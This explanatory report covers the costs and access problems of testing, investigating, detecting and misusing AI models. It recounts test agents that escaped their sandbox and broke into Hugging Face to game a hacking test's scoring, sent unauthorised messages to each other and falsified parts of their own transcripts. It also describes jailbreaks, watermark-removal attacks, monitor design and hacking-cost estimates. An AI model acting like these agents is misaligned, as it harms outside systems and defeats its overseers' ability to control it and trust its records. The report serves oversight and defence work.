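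Developers sometimes give testers free API credits. Donors have also paid for independent testing, but Tech Policy Press describes their support as unpredictable and insufficient. Some tests have large costs besides compute. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000. By comparison, the 480 attempts would cost $55,200 at most.

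A developer can also limit what testers may recommend. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, but a fix that took two months would have been out of scope.

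The version outsiders test may not be the one the public gets. In April 2026 AISI spent six hours testing GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a way around them that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Checking the fix might not have taken much longer than finding the flaw.

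In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the decision and notes that Anthropic had let AISI test the model's predecessor, Mythos 5. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents in its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests after this, which might explain the refusal, but neither side has confirmed a connection.

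METR tested Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the model underlying Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cites METR's findings to support its view that the model adds little risk by speeding up AI research. Those findings don't replace a test of hacking ability, which is AISI's speciality. AISI can afford some of the most expensive hacking tests, but it couldn't run them on Mythos 5.1 before the launch.

After a release, anyone can pay to use a closed model, but the developer still controls what they can access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked some test prompts and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes testers who couldn't readily tell which model they were getting, so their scores may combine results from both. Anthropic also kept all prompts for 30 days, so some testers held back their private questions.

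### How Hugging Face analysed the breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the site to cheat on the test. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model for internal use only and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

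Hugging Face stopped the attack on 13 July and published a first account on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. The responders therefore did their first analysis without knowing whose model had attacked them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's team analyzed more than 17,000 logged events after an attack. The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but this meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters blocked it because they couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It estimates that it finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the stolen passwords and keys in the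 logs weren't sent to an outside provider.

According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the total was about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Many of the records came from a server elsewhere that the agents had taken over and used as a base. While stopping the attack, the responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from that server, and they then matched them with their own. GLM-5.2 also helped them decipher most of the code the agents had encrypted.

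### Who else could run GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 has 743 billion parameters according to vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.2*, and 753 billion according to Nvidia's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview*. The table below assumes 750 billion. Nvidia's 4-bit version takes more than half a byte per parameter because Nvidia compressed only the experts to 4 bits, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

| Version | Memory for the weights | Hardware that holds it | Cost at late-2026 prices |
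|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,500 GB | 24 H100s | $72 to $108 an hour |
| 8-bit | 750 GB | 16 H100s, or one server with eight H200s | $48 to $72 an hour for the H100s |
| 4-bit | 465 GB | Six 96 GB workstation cards | $96,000 to buy, without the computer |

vLLM calls the 8-bit version the practical default. A day on 16 rented H100s would cost about $1,150 to $1,730, which a hospital or a medium-sized company could pay. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop machines would be enough. They have 128 GB each, or 512 GB in total, so the 4-bit version would just fit.

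Reading the logs takes little time. If each of the 17,600 actions took up 1,000 tokens, reading them all once with 39 billion active parameters would take

2 × 39 billion × 17.6 million ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations

or about ten minutes on eight H100-class chips at 30% of their peak speed. Agents reread their material many times and write a lot of notes, so a few hours for the whole job is plausible.

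Many organisations could therefore pay for such an analysis, but far fewer could set one up in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face's engineers work with open-weight models every day, but most companies' security teams do not. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model before they need it. A company that rents the hardware also loses some of the privacy that Hugging Face kept. Another reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model, which could run on a gaming card, would be good enough. Hugging Face doesn't describe testing a smaller model, so its account doesn't settle this.

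The responders could see from the logs what the agents had done, but not why. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The outside investigators later read the agents' reasoning and concluded that most of them were trying to find out how the test was scored.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits.

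| Subject | The investigators' terms | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days, later extended to six over three visits | To clear up questions and supply fuller data |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July | From the agents' first administrator access to an internal system until the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face |
| Main model | No queries | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and its own researchers couldn't use it either |
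| Timing of actions | Start and end times for each transcript only | Recovering the rest would have taken too much time and compute |
| Agents' reasoning | 30 direct quotations, down from over 100 in a private report | Intellectual property |

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents were thinking and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to fix them. The chosen dates left out the agents' unauthorised messages to each other in May and their later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems.

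The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's data themselves and had to request what they wanted. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They couldn't use these to estimate what share of the agents joined the attack, because the selection left out most of those that didn't. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. From these, the investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

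To check how complete the data was, the team also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts weren't fully reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, apparently as experiments.

OpenAI raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. The team also used about $400,000 of free credits, ten times the cost of all 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million, 1,300 of them would total 6.5 billion tokens. Reading them once would take 2.7 hours at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest.

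The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of this reading. OpenAI's hacking filters interfered, as commercial filters had with Hugging Face's work, until OpenAI gave the team a version of the model without them. The model made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have made, such as overlooking a large amount of data. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and the team couldn't rule out that it had lied about what it found.

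A model from another developer could have checked this. By the same arithmetic, GLM-5.2 would need about 475 H100-hours to read 6.5 billion tokens once, which would cost $1,400 to $2,100, plus the extra cost of handling long texts and writing up results. But OpenAI would have had to let another company's model process its confidential transcripts.

The team had no access to the main model, which made up about 95% of the agents involved, and no budget could have bought a substitute. With access, the team could have placed the model in similar situations and changed one detail at a time, for example by giving it only solvable tasks. The transcripts are weak evidence of what caused the agents' behavior because they show only what happened once. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff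 and automated searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the team got most of the transcripts and talked to nine researchers.

OpenAI had a sensible reason to lock the model away, since the model had just broken into another company. The same reason would apply to the most dangerous future models, so investigators may often be unable to query the model they most need to test. OpenAI could perhaps have run a few supervised experiments for them on an isolated machine, but its own researchers would also have needed an exception to the lockdown.

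OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a broad description of the scope and terms. The investigators state at the top that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't see what a less cautious version would have included.

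Hugging Face could decide for itself what to analyse and publish, because it had the logs, a downloaded model and the machines to run it. But it needed OpenAI to tell it which models had attacked it. The investigators had far more data about the agents than Hugging Face, and probably far more compute, but OpenAI could refuse any request they made.

### Vetted access for defenders

Some developers lift restrictions for defenders they have checked, to try to solve the problem Hugging Face had with filters. In April 2026, security companies joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gave them a special model and a share of $10 million in API credits, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The same month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and companies that maintain critical software.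 After the breach, OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme, which Martin says gives access to OpenAI's leading models without the restrictive filters.

The case for these schemes is that they give defenders the strongest models without giving them to everyone. The filters seem useful against attackers. METR thought OpenAI's hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions if they had been on. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). But removing the filters for everyone would help attackers too, and Hugging Face itself said its experience was not an argument against safety measures.

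A defender who hasn't already joined may get access too late. Hugging Face published its analysis before OpenAI contacted it. A member also has to send its evidence to the developer. In this case, a victim using OpenAI's service would have sent stolen passwords and attack records to OpenAI without knowing that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. Hugging Face hasn't named the commercial services it tried.

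Developers and governments also decide which organisations get access as defenders. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September. In April, Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the US feared they were at a disadvantage. It added that even CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly had no access to Mythos.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, prefers open models because defenders can use them without permission. His company's business depends on such models, but its experience supports him on this point. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends using both open and closed models. She has an interest too, since she teaches a course on local models for forensic work, but her advice fits the breach. A local model is available immediately and keeps the evidence private. A stronger commercial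 model can help with what the local one can't solve, if the victim already has access and is willing to share the material.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work temporarily inside an AI company, with access to its staff, unreleased models and internal records. The main argument for them is that testing before a release may come too late. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the breach, so ordinary pre-release testing wouldn't have covered it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote on X that a smart misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

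OpenAI's technical report describes several early warnings that an outsider on site might have followed up. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, and the staff on duty advised no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got out again through a different flaw.

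OpenAI's own employees saw these signs, but the managers responsible for handling incidents didn't understand what the messages between agents meant. An outside evaluator could easily have missed the problem too, or noticed it but had no power to delay the restart. Besides day-to-day access to the models, embedded evaluators would need to see the security alerts and be able to take their concerns to someone with the authority to stop a test.

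Shorter arrangements of this kind already exist. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review confidential evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which confidential evidence it published. Because four companies took part, METR could look for problems that several of them shared, which isn't possible when investigating a single incident.

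Developers worry that each outsider with access to unreleased models or trade secrets increases the risk of a leak. Evaluators have to worry about their independence. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." This applies to all outside testers, but those who work in the company's offices and depend on its staff for data have more reason to avoid conflict.

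METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure. A contract could remove more by setting the evaluators' access in advance, limiting redactions to security and trade secrets, and naming a neutral person to settle disputes. The agreement with OpenAI provided for one two-day visit. The investigators got the data behind their main figures on the third visit, which happened because OpenAI chose to invite them back.

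## The hardware needed to detect AI output and misuse

Most people who have to judge AI output never test the model behind it. A teacher with an essay or a newsroom with a video clip often doesn't know which model made it, or whether one did. Developers have a related problem when they look for a few harmful requests among millions of ordinary ones. The detectors used by all these groups generally need far less hardware than the models that produce the output.

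### AI-written text

Many text detectors run a language model over a passage and record the probability it gives each token. Language models tend to pick likely tokens, so AI-written text is usually more predictable than human writing. A recipe is predictable whoever wrote it, though, so Binoculars, a well-known detector, corrects for this with a second model. It uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability:

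score = average surprisal of the actual tokens ÷ average surprisal of the tokens the second model predicts

CPD, a detector introduced in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), needs only one model. For each token, it compares the probability given all the preceding text with the probability given just the previous token. It then subtracts the difference that would be normal if the model had written the passage itself. A low score suggests that AI wrote the passage.

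The CPD paper compared CPD with Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, a similar two-model detector. All three used versions of Falcon-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Each detector had a threshold set to wrongly flag about 5% of human texts in one collection, and kept that threshold for a different collection.

| Detector | GPU memory | Seconds per text | Same collection: AI texts caught / false alarms | Different collection: AI texts caught / false alarms |
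|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 28.2 GB | 0.23 | 23% / 4% | 57% / 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 28.2 GB | 0.23 | 25% / 4% | 49% / 25% |
| CPD | 15.8 GB | 0.18 | 78% / 4% | 70% / 7% |

The two-model detectors need more memory than a 24 GB gaming card has and still did worse. A newer and larger model didn't help CPD either. CPD caught 74% of the AI texts in the first collection with a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2021, but 62% with Llama 3.1 8B. These figures may overstate how well CPD works, because its designers ran the tests and none of the texts came from a 2026 model.

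Short or disguised AI texts are harder to detect. CPD caught 40% of AI texts on average when given only the first 64 tokens (about 50 words), compared with 80% when given 256 tokens. It caught 46% of AI drafts that a rewriting tool had made sound more human.

Lighter detectors also exist. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes one with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and the detector in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) usually uses less than 8 GB of memory and takes a few seconds per document. The smallest detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, used some with 0.28 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, these take 0.56 GB of memory, small enough for a phone.

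### Images, audio and video

An image detector typically shrinks a picture to a fixed size and passes it through a neural network trained on real and fake pictures. The network outputs a probability that the picture is fake. Video detectors may also compare successive frames, and audio detectors often analyse a spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time.

In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) ran 36 image detectors on the same 100 pictures, 79 of them fake. They picked difficult cases, such as real photos with one small AI edit, and most of the pictures were at most 256 pixels on the longer side. The table shows some of the results.

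| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Real pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Paid service | 99% | 14% |
| Reality Defender | Paid service | 84% | 10% |
| Hive | Paid service | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini | General vision model | 52% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General vision model | 35% | 0% |
| ntire2026_deepfake | Free, on the user's own GPU | 54% | 19% |
| dima806_ai_vs_real | Free, on the user's own GPU | 100% | 90% |
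| GenD-DINOv3-L | Free, on the user's own GPU | 24% | 29% |

GenD-DINOv3-L is built on a network with about 300 million parameters, so its weights would fit on a phone, but in this test it flagged real pictures more often than fakes. The dima806 detector was right 81% of the time only because most of the pictures were fake, and calling every picture fake would have been right 79% of the time.

Many detectors also fail on fakes from social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on fakes that people shared in 2024, in which no paid service reached 90% accuracy. Free detectors lost roughly half their AUROC, which would leave even a near-perfect detector performing at about chance.

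*DF26* (2026) reports that two video detectors did much worse on videos from commercial generators than on videos from open-source ones, and one of the two was close to chance in every kind of scene. The paper cautions that the commercial videos may differ in other ways, such as quality. But detectors learn the traces of the generators in their training data, and researchers can make as many examples as they like with a free generator but have to pay for commercial ones. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which tested detectors on real political deepfakes, notes that companies typically keep updating their paid detectors. These updates probably explain why the best of the paid detectors lead better than any difference in hardware does.

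### Watermarks and signed files

Some developers make their output easier to recognise by attaching a Content Credential, a signed record of how a file was made or edited. Checking the signature takes almost no computing power. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach these records to photos as the user takes them, according to 9to5Google. But the records are easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot.

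A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, and it can survive a screenshot. In October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can check an image, video or audio file for SynthID, Google's watermark, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* reports. The site covers files from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, but not from Meta, which has its own watermark.

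Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* says users have to log in and get about ten checks a day. Google set these limits to stop people from testing altered files until they find a way to remove the watermark, not to save computing power. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), organisations have been able to build checks for the company's output into their own software since July.

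Text watermarks work through the choice of words. In SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, a secret key and the preceding tokens give each possible next token a score that looks random. The software then favours high-scoring tokens among the likely ones. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and test whether their average is higher than expected by chance. This doesn't require running a language model, so a laptop could do it, but only the developer has the key.

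Anthropic now adds a version of this watermark to text from new Claude models (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026). The detector is in private preview and open only to eligible organisations such as regulators, police, news media and fact-checkers.

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than a high score from an ordinary detector, though it may only show that AI processed the content. Google's site gives the same result for a generated picture and a retouched photo. Text that Claude only proofread or translated can also carry the mark, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The absence of a watermark proves very little, since the model may not add one or someone may have removed it. Search Engine Journal describes a rewriting attack that defeated seven watermarking methods almost completely, at $0.88 per million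 tokens, or about a tenth of a cent for a thousand-word article. The researchers didn't test the attack on Claude's watermark.

### Screening requests for harmful use

A misuse classifier processes a user's prompt and the model's reply as it is generated, and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. If the probability is too high, the host stops the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's system, which used separate language models as classifiers, added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve Claude.

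Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut most of that cost with a cascade, in which a cheap check covers everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one:

cost per exchange = cost of the first check + share passed on × cost of the second check

In the first cascade, a small language model checked all traffic first, at about a third of the cost of the second check, and passed about 10% of it on to that check. The cascade therefore cost about 43% (1/3 + 0.10) as much as running the second check on everything.

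Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small model with a simple probe that reads the main model's internal activity, like the probes that detect lies. The main model has already produced that activity, so the probe adds little computation. For a model with 46 layers, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the compute needed fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's. The published figures show the same drop.

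| System | Added computing, relative to the earlier classifiers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the earlier classifiers still added about 23.7%, the final system adds about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The cascade accounts for only part of the reduction, because switching to a newer classifier with a more efficient set-up had already cut the computing power needed for the 150% system to a third. The system that used the least computing power was also the hardest to defeat. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness.

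Agents are more expensive to monitor, because a user can split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent. The monitor may then need to reread the whole conversation at every message. For a conversation of 70 messages of equal length, that means processing

1 + 2 + … + 70 = 2,485

message-lengths, about 35 times as many as reading each message once. Caching can remove much of this extra work.

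Reading more text doesn't help a monitor that checks for the wrong thing. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on agents that had received malicious instructions hidden in content such as emails. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the messages scored 0.52.

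### What a large platform would pay

The cost of screening is

number of items × GPU-seconds per item ÷ 3,600 × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a social media platform receives 10 million posts a day, each with a text and a picture. CPD takes 0.176 seconds per text and fits on a 24 GB card, which rents for $0.53 an hour. If that card is as fast as the one in the tests:

10 million × 0.176 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 489 GPU-hours, or $259 a day

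About 20 cards running around the clock could do this. An image network with 300 million parameters would take about 0.01 seconds per picture, and processing all of them would cost about $15 a day.

A general vision model costs far more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, checking one picture costs 1.2 cents, assuming 1,000 tokens for the picture and 100 for the answer, so checking every picture would cost $120,000 a day. If the small network checked everything first and passed 5% on to the general model, the total would fall to about $6,000 a day.

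But a cascade can't catch a fake that the first check lets through. DRCT, the free detector that best ranked pictures by how likely they were to be fake in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, caught only 35% of fakes at its preset threshold. To catch more, the platform would have to lower the threshold, which would also send more real pictures to the expensive model. The dima806 detector missed no fakes, but it would send 90% of the real pictures to the expensive model, so it would save almost nothing.

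### How many flags are correct

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common fakes are. If a detector catches a share c of fakes and wrongly flags a share f of real items, and a share p of all items are fake, then

share of flags that are correct = c × p ÷ (c × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to Neural Defend's results on pictures and CPD's on the different collection of English texts.

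| Share of items that are fake or AI-written | Neural Defend: correct flags | CPD: correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 91% |
| 10% | 43% | 53% |
| 1% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 1% |

Neural Defend flagged three of the test's 21 real pictures as fake. With so few pictures, its true false-alarm rate for pictures like these could plausibly be from 3% to 36%. Even at 3%, three quarters of its flags would be wrong if 1% of pictures were fake.

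At that level, a detector as sensitive as Neural Defend could wrongly flag only about one in 900 real pictures if nine in ten of its flags are to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is this low, a tester would need to run it on about 2,700 real pictures with no false alarms. Collecting a representative set of that size is much more work than running the detector on it.

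Reviewing false alarms can also cost a platform far more than its GPUs do. If 1% of the 10 million posts were AI-written, CPD would correctly flag about 70,000 and wrongly flag about 688,000. Reviewing each flagged post for one minute would take 12,600 hours, a full day's work for almost 1,600 people, and they often couldn't tell from the text alone whether AI had written a post. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more AI posts.

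Misuse classifiers have the same problem. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of traffic. If one exchange in 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught them all, only 2% of its refusals would be correct. A developer can accept this because a wrongly refused user loses one answer, although such refusals held up Hugging Face's responders in July. A teacher who accuses a student with the same odds of being right does much more harm. The main results of Pramod and colleagues are for monitors that are allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless runs, 200 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's system. Those results don't show how well the monitors would work on a busy service.

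### Why filters don't protect private copies

A model's host runs its filter as a separate program before, during or after the model generates its output, and customers can't access that program. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it, which is how Together could offer Kimi K3 without Moonshot's filter.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of open-weight models can easily disable any safeguard outside the model. The developer also can't monitor or recall private copies. The paper's example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. A text watermark like SynthID has the same weakness, because the software adds it when choosing tokens, and the owner of a private copy can use other software.

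Developers can instead build protection into the weights, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. This is harder to undo, but someone with enough data and computing power can still do it by retraining the model. Without such protection, harmful output from a private copy often can't be detected until the user posts it or sends it to someone, and by then only ordinary detectors are likely to help.

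### Who is left out

A small newsroom can afford the computing. Asking a general vision model about 50 pictures a day would cost about 60 cents a day at the prices above. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, though, any model that caught more than about half the fakes also flagged nearly every real picture. One user would need five days to check the same 50 pictures on Google's watermark site. The best of the paid services may be a better choice, but the newsroom would have to send them unpublished material and couldn't inspect how they reach their results.

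Fact-checkers who work in languages other than English have a bigger problem, which better hardware wouldn't solve. With a threshold set on English texts, CPD caught 79% of AI texts in French, 23% in Arabic and 21% in Russian. It also wrongly flagged 11% of human-written texts in Arabic. Falcon-7B, the model CPD uses, was trained mainly on English and French text, which probably explains much of the gap.

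The Kazakh study shows how little computing it takes to build detectors for a neglected language. Training and testing one detector took about ten minutes on a 16 GB card, and all the experiments took about 25 hours. Renting gaming cards for that work would cost $13 to $27, depending on how many sessions used two cards. Finding suitable training texts is harder. Kazakh is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, so the researchers converted some training passages to Latin to prepare the detectors for both.

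In court, a detector's error rate matters as much as its result, and someone accused of faking evidence should be able to challenge both. That is difficult when the detector is a paid service whose owner keeps its workings secret and often changes it. Watermark checks should produce far fewer false alarms, but developers control who can run them. Police and regulators can apply to use Claude's text detector, but Anthropic doesn't include defence lawyers in its examples of who can apply. A defence lawyer could run the check on a laptop if Anthropic shared the key, but anyone with the key could also forge the watermark or test whether they had removed it.

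## What misuse costs and who can pay for it

People who misuse AI models need a model that is good enough for the job, a way past its refusals, enough computing power to produce what they want, and the skill to use it. Which of these matters most depends on the job. A scammer who wants a million messages of 300 tokens each needs 300 million tokens. At 60 cents per million tokens, the price mentioned earlier for an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, that costs $180. The scammer still has to get the messages past spam filters, deal with the people who reply, and collect the money, and more hardware helps with little of that.

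Breaking into companies takes a much stronger model and far more tokens per victim, but a person can make sexual images of a classmate with a gaming graphics card, or just an app.

### What open models offer a hacker

In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of open and closed models on hacking. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also tested the models on simulated network attacks, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. For each open model, it then looked for a closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates.

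| Open model | Closed model with similar results on short tasks | Closed model with similar results on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | $46, against $85 for either Opus model |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 |

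AISI estimates that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It trusts its results on the short tasks more than those on the networks because it has only a few networks. A model that gets stuck in a network may lack a hacking skill or just lose track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than these results show.

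*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also found the model's hacking ability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6.

DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about a seventieth as much per run as Opus 4.5, but an attacker gains nothing from cheap runs that all get stuck at the same step. AISI also compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, and the open model was cheaper in both pairs. GLM-5.2 was about 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 ($6.12 per task versus $15.17), and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 ($0.28 versus $12.50).

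These figures use the prices that developers advertise for their own services, where the developer can log every request. AISI ran the open models elsewhere and warns that the real cost may differ. A criminal who wants privacy has to rent hardware to run the model, which costs much more. DeepSeek V4-Pro takes about 960 GB of memory, so it needs about 16 H100s, which rent for $48 to $72 an hour in total. One hour of rental costs 40 to 60 times as much as the $1.19 run. A gang that keeps the chips busy with dozens of attacks at once can spread the cost, but someone with a single target would spend most of the money on privacy.

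### One success in ten for Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

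At that rate, one success costs about ten runs. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists Moonshot's launch prices as $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. Suppose that 95% of the 100 million tokens are cached, 4.5% are new input and 0.5% are output:

95 × $0.30 + 4.5 × $3 + 0.5 × $15 = $49.50

Ten runs would then cost about $500. If the true success rate is 10%, an attacker who buys ten runs has a 65% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to measure that rate well. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, which would put the cost of a success between about $110 and $20,000.

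Running Kimi K3 privately would cost more, but not hugely more. The 32 H100s that can hold it rent for $96 to $144 an hour. If ten attempts ran side by side and finished in ten hours, the rent would be $960 to $1,440. That price might make a hobbyist hesitate, but it wouldn't deter an organised criminal group, since one ransom can be worth far more.

A successful attack on a real network probably costs more than any of these figures. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route through the network. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to steal or buy first. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it and gives it access.

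Kimi K3's results on harder technical work were much weaker. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on the test, which is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

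The institutes ran only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3, citing the specifics of its "hosting setup" without explaining further. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

The comparison also overstates how useful closed models are to criminals. The testers ran the American models with their external safeguards off, but ran Kimi K3 with its safeguards on. An ordinary customer could therefore get roughly the tested performance from Kimi K3, but would run into filters with the American models. A closed model that succeeds seven times in ten could cost seven times as much per run as Kimi K3 and still match its cost per success, but only for someone who can get it to carry out the attack.

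### The price of getting past refusals

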